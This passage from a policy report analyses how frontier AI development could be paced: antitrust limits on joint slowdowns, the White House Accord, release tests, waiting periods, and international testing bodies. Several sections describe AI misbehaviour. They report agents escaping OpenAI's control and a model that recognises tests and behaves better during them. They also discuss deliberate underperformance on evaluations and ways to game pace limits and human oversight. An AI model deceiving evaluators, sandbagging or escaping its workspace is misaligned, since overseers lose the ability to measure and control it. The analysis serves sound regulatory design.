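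The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord omits the main point of Amodei's plan, a limit on pace. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* adds that the Accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

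The three arrangements have different members:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum (2025) | White House Accord | Reported founder of the standards body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | No |

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. No Chinese developer belongs to any of the three groups. A strict standard from the new authority would therefore bind at most three of the eight companies in the table unless others joined.

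### Why a slowdown can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they can charge more for each loaf. AI developers that agree to improve their models more slowly might not raise prices, but their customers get a worse product for the same money. A court could treat both agreements as restrictions on output.

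Courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. Under the "rule of reason", they weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against the harm it does. Some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, are usually illegal "per se", so courts condemn them without weighing benefits against harm. Holland & Knight thinks this distinction would decide the outcome for a pacing agreement, because even a compelling safety reason would be unlikely to save one that a court puts in the per se category.

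The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, refusing to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who want to slow down together make a similar argument, although the possible harm is far greater.

How the companies arrange a pause matters a great deal. Felstead assesses four versions of coordinated pausing:

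| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Companies promise each other to pause if any model fails a test | High, with a risk of per se treatment |
| Shared auditor | Each company promises the same auditor to pause if any company's model fails | High, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
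| Law | The government requires the pause | None |

A shared auditor helps the companies' legal case because the results of objective tests, rather than the companies' own judgement, would determine when they pause. A company could also compare the arrangement to a sports league, whose teams must agree on rules before they can play, but a court might not be convinced because developers can sell AI without agreeing on how fast to develop it.

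### What the law protects and what a waiver would add

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint work. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage research and extended it to production in 1993. It covers contracts for joint research, testing and production, and for exchanging research data. Courts must judge these contracts under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a venture can also limit the damages they might owe.

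Limiting damages to the actual loss could save companies in a notified venture a lot of money. If a court found that an agreement had cost 20 million subscribers $30 each, their loss would be $600 million. A successful antitrust plaintiff normally receives three times the loss, which would be $1.8 billion, but the companies in a notified venture would owe only the $600 million.

Cross-company testing and joint safety research would probably fall under the Act. A joint pause probably would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or distribute their products, or that divide up a market. Felstead suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for time-limited, reviewable pauses that respond to a specific danger.

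In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Antitrust agencies can give companies some reassurance without a new law. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it. It could also issue new guidelines with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, to replace those the two agencies withdrew in December 2024. But customers and rivals could still sue, and the next administration could reverse the agencies' position.

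A president's approval gives companies little protection from competition law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and later argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged it. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that such approval gave them no immunity, since Congress had not authorised it. Trump's signature on the Accord would therefore be a weak defence if the companies used its regular meetings to agree on a slower pace.

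Only Congress could reliably block private lawsuits. In 2015, it exempted companies' exchanges of information about cyberattacks from antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance that help to prevent serious risks from frontier models, and Felstead supports it. The exemption would make the Frontier Model Forum's work legally safer, but companies could not be sure that a joint slowdown counted as "assistance".

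Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that in October the companies were seeking a broad exemption from Congress and federal regulators that would let them slow development together. This went much further than a waiver for conversations. The administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted protection from competitors. The companies would not need an exemption if Congress set the limit itself, because obeying a legal requirement to pause does not violate antitrust law.

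### The lawsuit and the FTC investigation

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google on 18 September in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. According to Huamani, they also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

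The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down independently. Their lead lawyer even warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. But competition discourages individual restraint, as the race models show.

The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and courts do not infer one just because rivals behave alike. Three executives publicly supported a fourth's essay, which is unusual evidence, but none of them promised to delay a particular model. The plaintiffs must also show that customers lost something, which is difficult because it means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. The case appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling on either point by early December.

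The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies falls under a different part of the law, covering unfair and deceptive practices and probably harm to consumers from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September, and Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether anyone had broken the law.

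No federal antitrust case over the slowdown has become public, but Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that request more safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions.

### The cartel objection

The day after Amodei published his plan, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to large companies writing them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

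One version of the objection is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If the required audits and controls cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) argues that the six signatories already had everything the Accord requires. If Congress turns the Accord into law, the signatories will have written rules they already meet, while smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights will have to build new departments.

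Rules can avoid most of this problem by applying only to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would. The article's claim about existing controls also overlooks whether those controls work. OpenAI had monitors before the Hugging Face attack, and outside testers later found weaknesses in them. A strict external auditor could therefore make even the largest companies do more.

The complaint that a joint slowdown protects whoever is ahead is harder to answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei writes that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company might agree to slow down because it would keep its advantage, which is also what its smaller rivals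 fear. If smaller rivals were exempt, they could catch up, but the leaders would have less reason to keep to the agreement.

The companies reply that they want the government involved. According to the Los Angeles Times version of Huamani's article (2026), Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements after Amodei's essay, but did not think OpenAI had to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. Amodei welcomed the Accord, but argued in November that voluntary promises are not enough because a single company that backs out can endanger the public. InfoCom reports that he wants binding federal rules, with states free to set stricter ones.

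This reply has some force. A company that wanted only to protect its market share would have little reason to invite states to write stricter rules. *Incumbent Advantage* itself observes that the Accord requires less than any of its signatories had publicly demanded, which suggests that the weak text reflects the administration's wishes at least as much as theirs. But the three companies behind the standards body chose to go ahead without federal oversight when they could not get it. They would then write the standards and probably provide most of the money, so smaller developers have good reason to worry about who will sit on the body's board.

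The objection applies much less to weaker forms of cooperation. Warning a rival about an attack or testing its model does not reduce what customers can buy. Companies could easily include smaller developers in both, and fear of antitrust law is a poor reason to avoid either practice.

### What made older self-regulators enforceable

FINRA works because US law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and because FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The companies have not explained what powers the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have. Under present law, OpenAI could continue releasing models even if the authority expelled it.

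The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no such legal powers. US electricity companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. Its teams, which include experts from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The heads of the companies learn each other's grades, so a bad one is embarrassing. A bad grade can also raise the plant's insurance costs.

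Managers at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO's criticism for years, and embarrassment was not enough to make them change. In March 1987 the government's nuclear regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that managers were still not dealing with the causes, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO had more influence once the company needed the regulator's permission to restart the plant.

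AI developers share one of the motives that led electricity companies to form INPO, since a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them. But most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies and could discuss their problems with one another without losing customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to hide their weaknesses and to use the standards against each other.

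Without a legal duty to join, an AI standards body would need another way to make expulsion a serious penalty. Insurers could charge non-members more, and the government could buy AI only from members. Members could also refuse to supply computing power to a company that broke the rules, but this might be illegal. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members, without giving a reason, to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms. The exchange lost partly because no government agency had the power to review its decision, and no agency could review the planned AI authority's decisions either.

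## Government safety rules and limits on the pace of development

A government can fine a developer that ignores a safety standard or forbid it to release a model. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have neither power. Government rules can speed up safety work in three ways. If a company must meet a condition before it can release a model, it has a reason to pay for research that helps it meet that condition. If companies must report their tests and accidents, other researchers find out which problems need work. And if companies must wait before their next step in development, researchers have longer to study existing models.

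### A rule that makes release depend on a test

The Hugging Face attack began with agents stuck on impossible tasks. A rule based on it could require developers, before releasing a model, to run the model as an agent on such tasks and show that it tries to leave its permitted workspace in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs with no attempts.

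Because the rule counts attempted escapes rather than successful ones, a developer can't pass just by isolating its agents better, which would take no new discovery. It needs a training method that removes the tendency to cheat. Nobody has a reliable one, so the rule gives developers a reason to support research into it.

Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $5 million. A method that gets the model through the test 30 days sooner is then worth $150 million to the developer, even if customers would pay nothing for it. That is about four times the Alignment Project's first round of grants.

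The developer might pass more cheaply by training the model on the test's own scenarios, for perhaps $2 million, and leaving its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. Suppose an honest solution costs $50 million, and a developer caught training to the test loses 60 days, which costs it $300 million. Cheating is then cheaper unless the regulator has more than a 16% chance of noticing. The regulator would therefore need new, secret scenarios for each model, and checks on the model after release.

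The rule produces only paperwork if existing models already pass the test, or if it just requires companies to describe how they look for escape attempts. But if nobody expects to pass the test, companies may spend their money on getting the rule repealed.

Car makers have responded to emissions rules both by adopting cleaner technology and by cheating on tests. In 1970 the US Congress required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, although no manufacturer had a practical way to do it. The government later granted an extra year with weaker interim limits, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters. Decades later, Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model that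 can tell a test from real use might similarly behave more safely during the test, without anyone at the company intending it.

Congress could set numerical limits on exhaust emissions in 1970 because engineers already knew how to measure them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the missing tests are a reason to legislate, because compulsory verification would draw investment and talent into the science of measurement. A legislature could address both points by first funding the development of the tests and announcing a date after which developers must pass them to release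 a model. This would give researchers both demand for their work and time to do it.

### What the laws in force require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

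Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a safety framework and assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and notify the office of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

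Under the code, a company may go ahead with a release only if it judges from the results that the risks are acceptable. But the company itself proposes what counts as acceptable, so the code creates less demand for new methods than the escape test would. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, too recently to show whether it will challenge a lenient definition. It can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

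California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires companies to disclose information. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they have used recognised standards and best practices, and companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). Companies have 15 days to report most incidents. The law does not require models to pass a state test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same emphasis on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports in the laws of New York and Illinois.

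*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes S.B. 53 as a way to produce evidence for better rules later. Legislating early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions and gives the government ways to check their claims.

The evidence from the first year is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for S.B. 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". A less cynical explanation is that a company will put fewer promises in a document that a state can enforce. Under either explanation, the law did not lead Anthropic to take extra precautions.

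Incident reporting has a larger gap. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices.

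S.B. 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property. The definitions also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but an agent that breaks out of a test without causing harm could easily fall outside them. Safety researchers most need to hear about failures like this because they reveal a problem before it becomes a disaster.

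*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set its own baseline standards for all AI companies and that independent bodies test models throughout training and use. It also lists SB 813, the bill on independent verification organisations, among those Newsom recently signed. Companies would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, according to Wiblin. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

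### The proposals of late 2026

The recommendations from California came out within three weeks of two federal proposals and Amodei's outline for a law. All four go beyond transparency:

| Proposal | Who tests models | What could stop a model | Limit on pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without federal approval | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release | Bounds on the growth of capabilities, or on what goes into developing them |
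| Amodei's principles | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | Government could block unsafe models | A wait of perhaps 60–90 days, and safety thresholds |
| California's recommendations | Evaluators licensed by the state | Emergency shutdown order | A cap on computing power for automated AI research |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. His reasons, reported in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, are consistent with the race models. He says that the profit motive is too strong and that a company that puts safety first may fall behind. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would require a licence for each advanced model. They think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although The Standard's *Democrat calls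 for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that an executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release.

If a developer needs a licence before it can sell a model, it loses money every day until it has convinced the regulator that the model is safe, so it will pay for tests that are quick and convincing. Without a licensing requirement, the government has to show that a model is dangerous while the developer is already selling it. But an understaffed regulator would hold up safe models too. For example, if six companies each apply every two months, the regulator gets three applications a month. If each review takes ten reviewers a month and the regulator has 20, it can finish only two reviews a month, and the queue grows by one model every month.

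A licence for release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. This omission is serious because nearly all the agents that escaped OpenAI's control in July ran an unreleased research model.

The SAFE AI Act draft would cover such models, because government evaluators would test each model before the company used it internally or released it, and the model would have to meet government standards. The draft also lets CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to state and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

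Two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, sponsor the bill. In a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. It would be easier to defend if CAISI spent the time developing the tests the standards need.

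Amodei offers an outline by the head of one of the companies to be regulated. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) sets out its five principles:

- Companies assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access.
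- A powerful new model must wait before it helps develop an even more advanced one.
- Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write reporting requirements that a reluctant company could not game. He also notes that the major developers already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. The safety thresholds would change more. They would work like the escape test, except that a developer that failed would have to stop advancing its models as well as delay a release. A working alignment method would therefore be even more valuable to it.

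Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. According to The Standard, their bills would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the House version would ban anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This pause would allow more time for safety work but would also prevent some of it, because many alignment experiments consist of training a model differently and seeing what changes. An exemption for safety research would solve this if the department could tell which research deserved it.

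### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period can also give people outside the AI companies time to take precautions. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* gives the example of better security around biology laboratories. How much time a waiting period provides depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

Suppose a company has just trained a model that doubles the speed of its research, and developing the next model would take 180 days with the old model's help. If the company uses the new model at once, it finishes in 90 days. If it waits 90 days before using the new model, it does half the work at the old speed and the rest in 45 days, so it finishes in 135 days, 45 days later. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would delay the company by 81 days, from day 18 to day 99.

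A wait of *W* days delays the next model by *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days, where *k* is the speed-up, as long as the work would take longer than *W* days at the old speed. The rule therefore slows ordinary progress a little and very fast progress a lot. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, which fits this pattern. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait.

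Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this delay to itself, which would set its research back a week if new models double the speed of research. Safety work is exempt, and this may matter more than the delay. Safety researchers can use the newest model during those two weeks while capabilities researchers cannot, which reverses the usual problem of safety teams getting access late. But the exemption is also the easiest part to abuse, because research on making a model follow instructions reliably is alignment work that also makes the model a better product and research assistant.

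### How to measure a limit on pace, and how to evade it

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level appear in a given country. A limit on capability targets the danger directly, but it requires precise measurement. METR estimated the recent speed-up at Anthropic at between 1.3 and 3 times, so it could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was breaking a law that capped the speed-up at 1.5 times.

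Companies could also make progress look slower than it is by putting little effort into getting a model's best performance during a test, or by training it to do badly. If a waiting period applied only to "much stronger" models, they could avoid it by advancing in small steps. For example, if the rule covered any model at least 20% better than the last one, five steps of 15% would double performance without triggering it, unless the regulator compared each model with the last one that had gone through a waiting period.

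Inputs such as computing power are easier to count. Under California's plan, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much they use for AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share. Wiblin warns that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work. Such a definition is hard to write because the same models do AI research and other work. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and some of that code presumably serves both customers and researchers.

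A cap on the share of computing power that a company may use for automated research weakens as the company grows. Suppose a company uses 30 of its 100 units for this research, and the state caps the share at 20%. The company must cut its use to 20 units. If its total computing power then triples within a year, the cap allows 60 units, twice what it used before the rule. A cap set at a fixed amount would avoid this, though more efficient methods would gradually weaken it too.

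A company can easily meet the formal requirements for human oversight without providing much real oversight. For example, it could have an employee approve every change that its AI researchers propose. If that employee approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day, each one gets less than a minute. An evaluator inside the company would notice this, but a regulator that only read the company's reports might not.

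Companies might also move research somewhere with weaker rules. Wiblin thinks they could not move their staff out of California within months, and that the state's laws can, with some limits, apply to any company that does business there. Relocation would be a bigger problem over several years.

### Public testing institutes

Somebody has to develop the tests that these rules require, and a company has little reason to pay for one that its rivals can use for free. The UK's AI Security Institute does a lot of this work. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that companies, universities and other governments can run the same tests. It also funds outside research through the Alignment Project.

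CAISI has had much less money. Congress set aside $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. METR raised commitments of about seven times that amount in six months of 2026. Australia's government announced in late 2025 that it would spend A$29.9 million on its own institute.

These bodies can find problems that a developer has missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the agent could take control of the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons, which a company may not be allowed to have.

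But CAISI found these flaws because OpenAI agreed to the tests. British law does not require developers to cooperate with the UK institute either. The draft SAFE AI Act would give CAISI legal powers, and it would then need many more people. Putting 15 evaluators in each of six companies, at $400,000 a year for each person and their equipment, would cost $36 million a year. Companies may also give less voluntary help to a regulator that can block a launch, since they will be more careful about what they show it.

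CAISI also isn't established in law, so the Commerce Department can reorganise or close it. In 2025 the department replaced the AI Safety Institute with CAISI and gave it new priorities. Researchers are less likely to build a career around a testing programme that the next Commerce Secretary could end. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a federal draft that would establish CAISI in law, under a director appointed by the secretary.

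### Slow laws, bad methods and captured regulators

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress offers some support for this. Saxena reports that the sponsors of a 269-page federal draft split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. By mid-September, none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP expects them to struggle to pass legislation, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

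California can act faster, though perhaps not fast enough. Wiblin cites evidence that AI systems could be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027. A law that California passes next year would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but passing one requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. In a special session, a bill can pass with a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to call that session, and he did not mention the cap on automated research when he welcomed the plan.

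Legislators can save time later by giving an agency the power to set and change limits, as the SAFE AI Act draft would. This also partly addresses the concern that laws will lock in bad methods. The EU code, for example, sets a state-of-the-art standard for evaluations rather than naming particular tests, so a company cannot rely on an obsolete one. A law that specified the escape test would need an amendment once models had learned to recognise it.

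The more discretion an agency has, the more companies gain by influencing it. In the Freedom Bunker article, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest developers to write rules that keep others out. Scientific American describes researchers who were suspicious of Anthropic's earlier call for a pause, made days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

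Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that it is sincere, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a sincere company can still propose rules that suit it. A legislature can reduce this danger by exempting small developers, requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each decision, and letting companies and the public challenge those decisions in court. Court challenges would take time, so emergency orders should probably take effect before courts review them.

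### Losing ground to China

If a rule halved the speed of American progress for a year while Chinese developers kept their pace, the Chinese developers would gain six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind, so they would almost catch up.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would not keep their pace if American companies slowed down, because much of it comes from following those companies. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods others have already proved, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. Lifland and colleagues make the same argument for domestic rules, because slower progress in American models would leave Chinese companies less to copy and steal. China is also short of chips, and each further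 step in capability takes several times more computing power.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. This is plausible for a short slowdown. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait delays each new model by 45 days. A company that trains two generations a year would lose about three months a year, so the lead could disappear in a little over two years if Chinese developers did not slow down. Keeping the lead under a longer limit would depend on Chinese developers slowing down too, either because they had less to copy or because their government had agreed to the limit.

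Holding finished models back from the public for longer would reduce the lead by less, since Chinese developers would also have to wait for them. But so would university researchers, who already get new models months after the companies' own staff. A rule that delays releases should therefore require developers to give outside safety researchers secure access in the meantime.

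## International bodies and shared research laboratories

A national law can slow developers at home but has little effect on those abroad. Governments that distrust each other can still cooperate on AI safety by pooling evidence about the risks, tests of AI models, research, or authority over developers. Pooling evidence requires almost nothing of a state, while pooling authority could require it to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or give up its most advanced AI projects.

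### A shared account of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, the participants agreed to convene an expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair its first report. The panel reviews published research and does not run experiments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the interim report of May 2024 as a joint effort by the EU, the UN and 30 countries, including the United States and China.

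A shared review shows funders and researchers where the evidence is weak. It can also shorten negotiations, because two governments that accept the same account of a risk can move on to discussing how to respond. States give up very little, since they nominate experts and allow their names to appear on the review without promising to act on its findings. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments might still try to steer such a review to serve their national interests.

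This design has got furthest of the four. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts the number of governments backing the report at 33, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 29. The higher figure seems to include international organisations, which probably explains most of the drop. But the United States reportedly withheld its support from the report's 2026 edition. That edition came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that a yearly review can miss the events that matter most.

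### Joint testing

In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists delegates from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, and they jointly tested a model in several languages.

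Joint testing saves work. Suppose nine institutes each want to test a new model for nine kinds of risk, and each kind takes one team a month. Working separately, they need 81 team-months. If each institute tests for one risk and shares its results, they need nine, and can use some of the time saved to repeat the most important tests. But a government has to trust a foreign institute's results, and may have to reveal test methods it would rather keep secret. Shared testing software helps with trust, and the network's pilot test used the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

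The network cannot make a company hand over a model. Amodei told the 2024 meeting that governments should make testing mandatory, because otherwise nobody can verify that companies follow their own safety plans. The members also contribute unequally. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

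### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because no European country wanted to pay for the largest accelerators alone. UNESCO backed the idea in 1950, twelve states signed the founding convention in 1953, and the laboratory was formally established in 1954. Its first accelerator started in 1957. By 2025 CERN had 25 member states, which together paid about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year.

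Few universities can afford safety experiments on very large models. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a computing cluster that several states would build and run together for safety research. The members could also use it to test ways of proving what a data centre is doing, because each member could check the results.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a more ambitious blueprint in January 2025. The proposed laboratory would bring together EU countries and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Research directors would have wide freedom to back risky projects, as they do at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Staff would do the most sensitive work, and universities and companies would do the rest under contract. The think tank estimates that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion, at least eight times CERN's yearly budget, with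 most of the money going to computing power.

The main objection to such a laboratory is that it would also advance AI capabilities. Under the European blueprint, it would aim to build trustworthy general-purpose AI, so it would train advanced models and become another competitor in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more risk. Supporters can reply that researchers need advanced models to study how they fail, and that a public laboratory has less reason than a company to rush a product to market. This reply is weaker if the member states want the laboratory in order to catch up with American and Chinese companies.

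A narrower laboratory could study models that companies have already trained, without training stronger ones itself. It would need far less money, but companies would have to trust it with their models' weights. Formally restricting its purpose would not be enough to remove the risks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that processors for safety experiments can also be used to build dangerous systems, and that a partner could plant a hidden flaw in shared equipment. But they think a member would find it hard to gain a secret lead on machines that everyone can watch.

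Another problem is that international projects can be slow. ITER, an international fusion project that includes the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private start-ups are on track to overtake it. If an AI laboratory took as long to open as CERN took to start its first large experiment, it would open in the 2030s. Renting computing power would shorten the wait, but members would still have to agree on the budget, the location and who owns the results.

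No group of states has founded a laboratory on this scale. The European Commission started a pilot called RAISE in late 2025 with about €107 million, but its main purpose is to help scientists use AI.

### Inspectors, or a single developer

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An AI inspectorate would check developers whose computing power exceeded a set threshold. It would speed up safety work mainly by making a slowdown in AI development credible, which would give researchers more time. It could also carry out the checks needed for the global step of Amodei's plan.

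A country's promise not to train any model above a certain size is hard to verify. A large data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors cannot tell from its electricity use whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. To find out, they need access to the machines or their records, which may also reveal the site's security measures and hardware weaknesses.

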